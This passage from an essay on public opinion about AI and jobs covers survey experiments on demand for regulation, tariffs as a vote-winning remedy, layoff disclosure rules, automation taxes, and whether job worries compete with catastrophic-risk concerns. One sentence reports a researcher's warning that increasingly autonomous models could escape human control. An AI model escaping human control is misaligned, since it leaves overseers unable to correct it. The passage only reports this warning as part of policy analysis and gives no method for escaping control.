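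Respondents considered scenarios in which workplace AI had different effects on jobs and profits. They wanted the strictest rules when people lost jobs and firms made no extra profit. Demand for regulation fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules overall than right-wing ones, but the scenario influenced answers across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters reacted as strongly as other groups.

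The result on profit is surprising, because if anger at greedy employers drove demand for regulation, layoffs that enriched the company should have increased it more. People seem instead to have been least tolerant of layoffs that benefited no one. They may also have assumed that a profitable firm would hire again or pay more tax.

This differs from the trade-off experiment, where gains left policy views unchanged. The likely reason is that Sacchi and Buzzelli asked about rules for the technology in the scenario, while most of the policies Magistro and colleagues listed were general ones people already had opinions on. The tax on replacing workers was an exception that did target the technology, but support for it didn't change either.

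The scenarios suggest that personal contact should produce the most demand for rules when people hear about a loss and see no gain. A friend's layoff usually fits this pattern, because the friend doesn't know whether profits rose and the people AI helped find work are in other social circles.

Support for "regulation" can also reflect a preference for safety without an equally strong preference about who is responsible or where the rules apply. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or public safety first, gave responsibility to either the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation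 first about 44%. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for who was responsible and where the proposal applied.

Respondents had no clear preference between government rules and firms' own rules for AI in the workplace, though they preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare. A person who tells a pollster that workplace AI needs regulating may therefore be content with a code of conduct that a firm writes for itself, although such a code is unlikely to save jobs.

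Support for regulating AI also didn't differ by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that people in all occupations worry about jobs. It could equally mean that something other than job worries produces the support, which fits the high support among retired Americans. The proposals don't show which explanation is right, because "safety" in them meant public safety, not job security.

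Europeans seem to want rules for AI rather than bans, according to a nine-country survey described in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026). Respondents used the technology and saw its benefits. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% of respondents gave neutral or "don't know" answers about whether AI is a good thing, so opinion there could still change a lot.

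American workers similarly want help more than they want AI stopped, according to a poll described in *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026). Eighty per cent of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes now to help workers move between jobs. They supported wage insurance, which tops up the pay of someone who has to take a worse-paid job, as well as free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs. Among workers, 69% thought AI could create more opportunity than it eliminates. The Milken Institute, which Kornbluh advises, and the Harris Poll, where Rodney works, ran the survey together, and the article argues for such programmes. None of the questions it reports mentions what the programmes would cost, so the 80% is best read as an upper limit.

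### A remedy that won votes without restoring jobs

Politicians can gain from a policy even if it doesn't work. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) studies the tariffs of Donald Trump's first term. From 2018, the United States taxed imports of steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods, and other countries retaliated against American exports. The researchers compared places by how many of their jobs were in industries that the tariffs protected or the retaliation hit.

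The American tariffs did not change employment in the protected industries. Foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal subsidies to farmers offset only part of the loss. But people in the places the tariffs protected most became less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and for Republicans in Congress. Retaliation only slightly weakened this support.

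Voters may have rewarded the government for taking their side. They may also have expected the jobs to come later, or been unaware that they hadn't arrived, since few people can check employment in their own industry. The government also chose which industries to protect, and may have favoured places where its support was already growing.

Politicians could also take credit for AI laws that leave many jobs unprotected. A law could forbid insurers to reject claims by software alone, and its sponsor could campaign on it for years while insurers went on cutting staff who do other work. Immigration limits are even easier to take credit for. Foreign Affairs points out that a government can often deport people without passing a new law and can then count the deportations, whereas retraining takes years and money. Governments may also promise compensation to get a new technology accepted, then lose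 interest once it is in use. By then, the people who gained from it have more influence than the people who lost.

Compensation can win votes too. Margalit found that George W. Bush lost fewer votes over trade where the government had approved more laid-off workers for help. But a tariff sends a signal to a whole town, including people who were never at risk, while retraining reaches only those who enrol. Even if politicians respond to what wins votes rather than what helps displaced workers, the word-of-mouth account predicts that these workers' friends would learn whether the remedy worked, because they would know whether the worker had found a job. That would matter only where displaced workers are common enough for most voters to know one.

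### The proposals on offer

New York has gone furthest on disclosure. State law requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the notice form has included a question about whether automation or other new technology is a reason. Employers who answer yes have to name the technology, such as AI. None of the hundreds of notices filed in the first few months cited technology as a reason. The forms don't show whether AI caused none of those layoffs or employers preferred not to report it.

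Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

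The item on vacancies matters most, because the public could learn from a quarterly count about unfilled jobs, which people mostly don't hear about by word of mouth. But employers would have to judge why they hadn't hired someone, and a manager who delayed hiring because of both high interest rates and a promising new tool could honestly give either reason.

Requiring employers to report "AI" where they now write "restructuring" could also change which remedies people want. By Di Tella and Rodrik's figures, of 1,000 people who heard about a closure, 290 would want import limits if they thought the work had gone to Cambodia, and 140 if they thought a machine had taken it. Low official counts of AI job losses could reduce demand for AI rules, since Arntz and colleagues found that information about automation reassured people who had expected worse.

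An automation tax can restrict automation and pay for compensation, but it can't do both for the same job. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year and software that could replace her costs $30,000. If the government taxes the replacement $20,000 a year, the employer still saves $10,000 by automating, so the clerk loses her job and the government collects $20,000 to help her. If the tax is $40,000, the employer keeps the clerk and the government collects nothing. Because savings from automation differ from job to job, a single tax across the economy would preserve some jobs and raise money from the loss of others.

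Defining what to tax is difficult. A tax on replacing workers would fall on an insurer that dismisses ten clerks but not on a new insurer that never employed any, so it would favour the newcomer. Partly for that reason, some economists would rather change how tax systems treat wages and equipment. Kornbluh and Rodney cite the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that taxing labour more heavily than capital in effect subsidises replacing workers, even where the machines add little to productivity.

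Few governments have tried either approach. The European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax in 2017. That year South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, a change that newspapers called the world's first robot tax. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in October 2025. Robot taxes have moderate support in surveys, at 3.51 out of 5 in the four-country study.

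OpenAI and Anthropic have published policy memos that suggest modernising taxes, creating public wealth funds and shortening the working week, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. These proposals mostly share out the gains from AI and would do little to slow it, which suits companies that sell it. They would better satisfy people who want retraining and a safety net than people who have seen a friend replaced and don't want to be replaced themselves.

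### Jobs and catastrophic risk

Most of the rules that AI safety researchers want are meant to keep people from losing control of the most powerful models, not to protect jobs. Governments or outside evaluators would test these models and perhaps slow their development. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that increasingly autonomous models could escape human control. Sacchi and Buzzelli argue that the debate he revived is too narrow, because an AI system that people fully control can still put them out of work.

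Lawmakers could adopt rules that protect jobs without adopting rules on dangerous models, or the reverse. A limit on software in claims departments wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model, and a claims handler could still lose their job to a model that passed a safety test. A general slowdown would serve both purposes, because delaying the strongest models would also delay some of the job losses.

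There is some evidence that the two demands go together. In all 11 countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli studied, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. One authority could in principle handle both problems. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred safety to innovation to about the same degree for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or expected it to affect them personally. Concern about one use of AI doesn't seem to reduce concern about others.

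In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about an AI catastrophe displaces worry about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people, participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The question here is the reverse, and nobody has shown that a story about job loss leaves concern about catastrophe intact. But the experiments count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide up.

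Politicians and campaigners have limited time, so how people rank their concerns may matter more than which concerns they have. In the 2023 survey comparing AI with offshoring, respondents ranked losing jobs above every other concern about AI, including its military use. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs mobilised people more than messages about extinction. A campaign for rules on catastrophic risk could gain supporters by talking about jobs, but those supporters might settle for retraining. Concern about jobs could also help such a campaign if it got legislators interested in AI and they then took up the tests and inspections that specialists had already drafted.

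Kuchler and Zafar found that losing a job hardly changed most of people's other economic expectations, so knowing someone who lost a job to AI is unlikely to greatly increase demand for policies to keep advanced AI under control. A friend's layoff shows that software can do a clerk's work, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can control a much more capable system.

An experiment could test whether worry about losing a job to AI also raises support for AI safety rules. Researchers would show some workers a video of ChatGPT doing their job and others a neutral video. They would then ask how strongly each person supports limits on AI at work, tests for the most powerful models, and retraining, and have them rank the three. Higher support for testing as well as for workplace limits would show that it does. If the video left support for testing unchanged but lowered its rank, job protections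 would be competing with safety rules for attention, even though most people want both.
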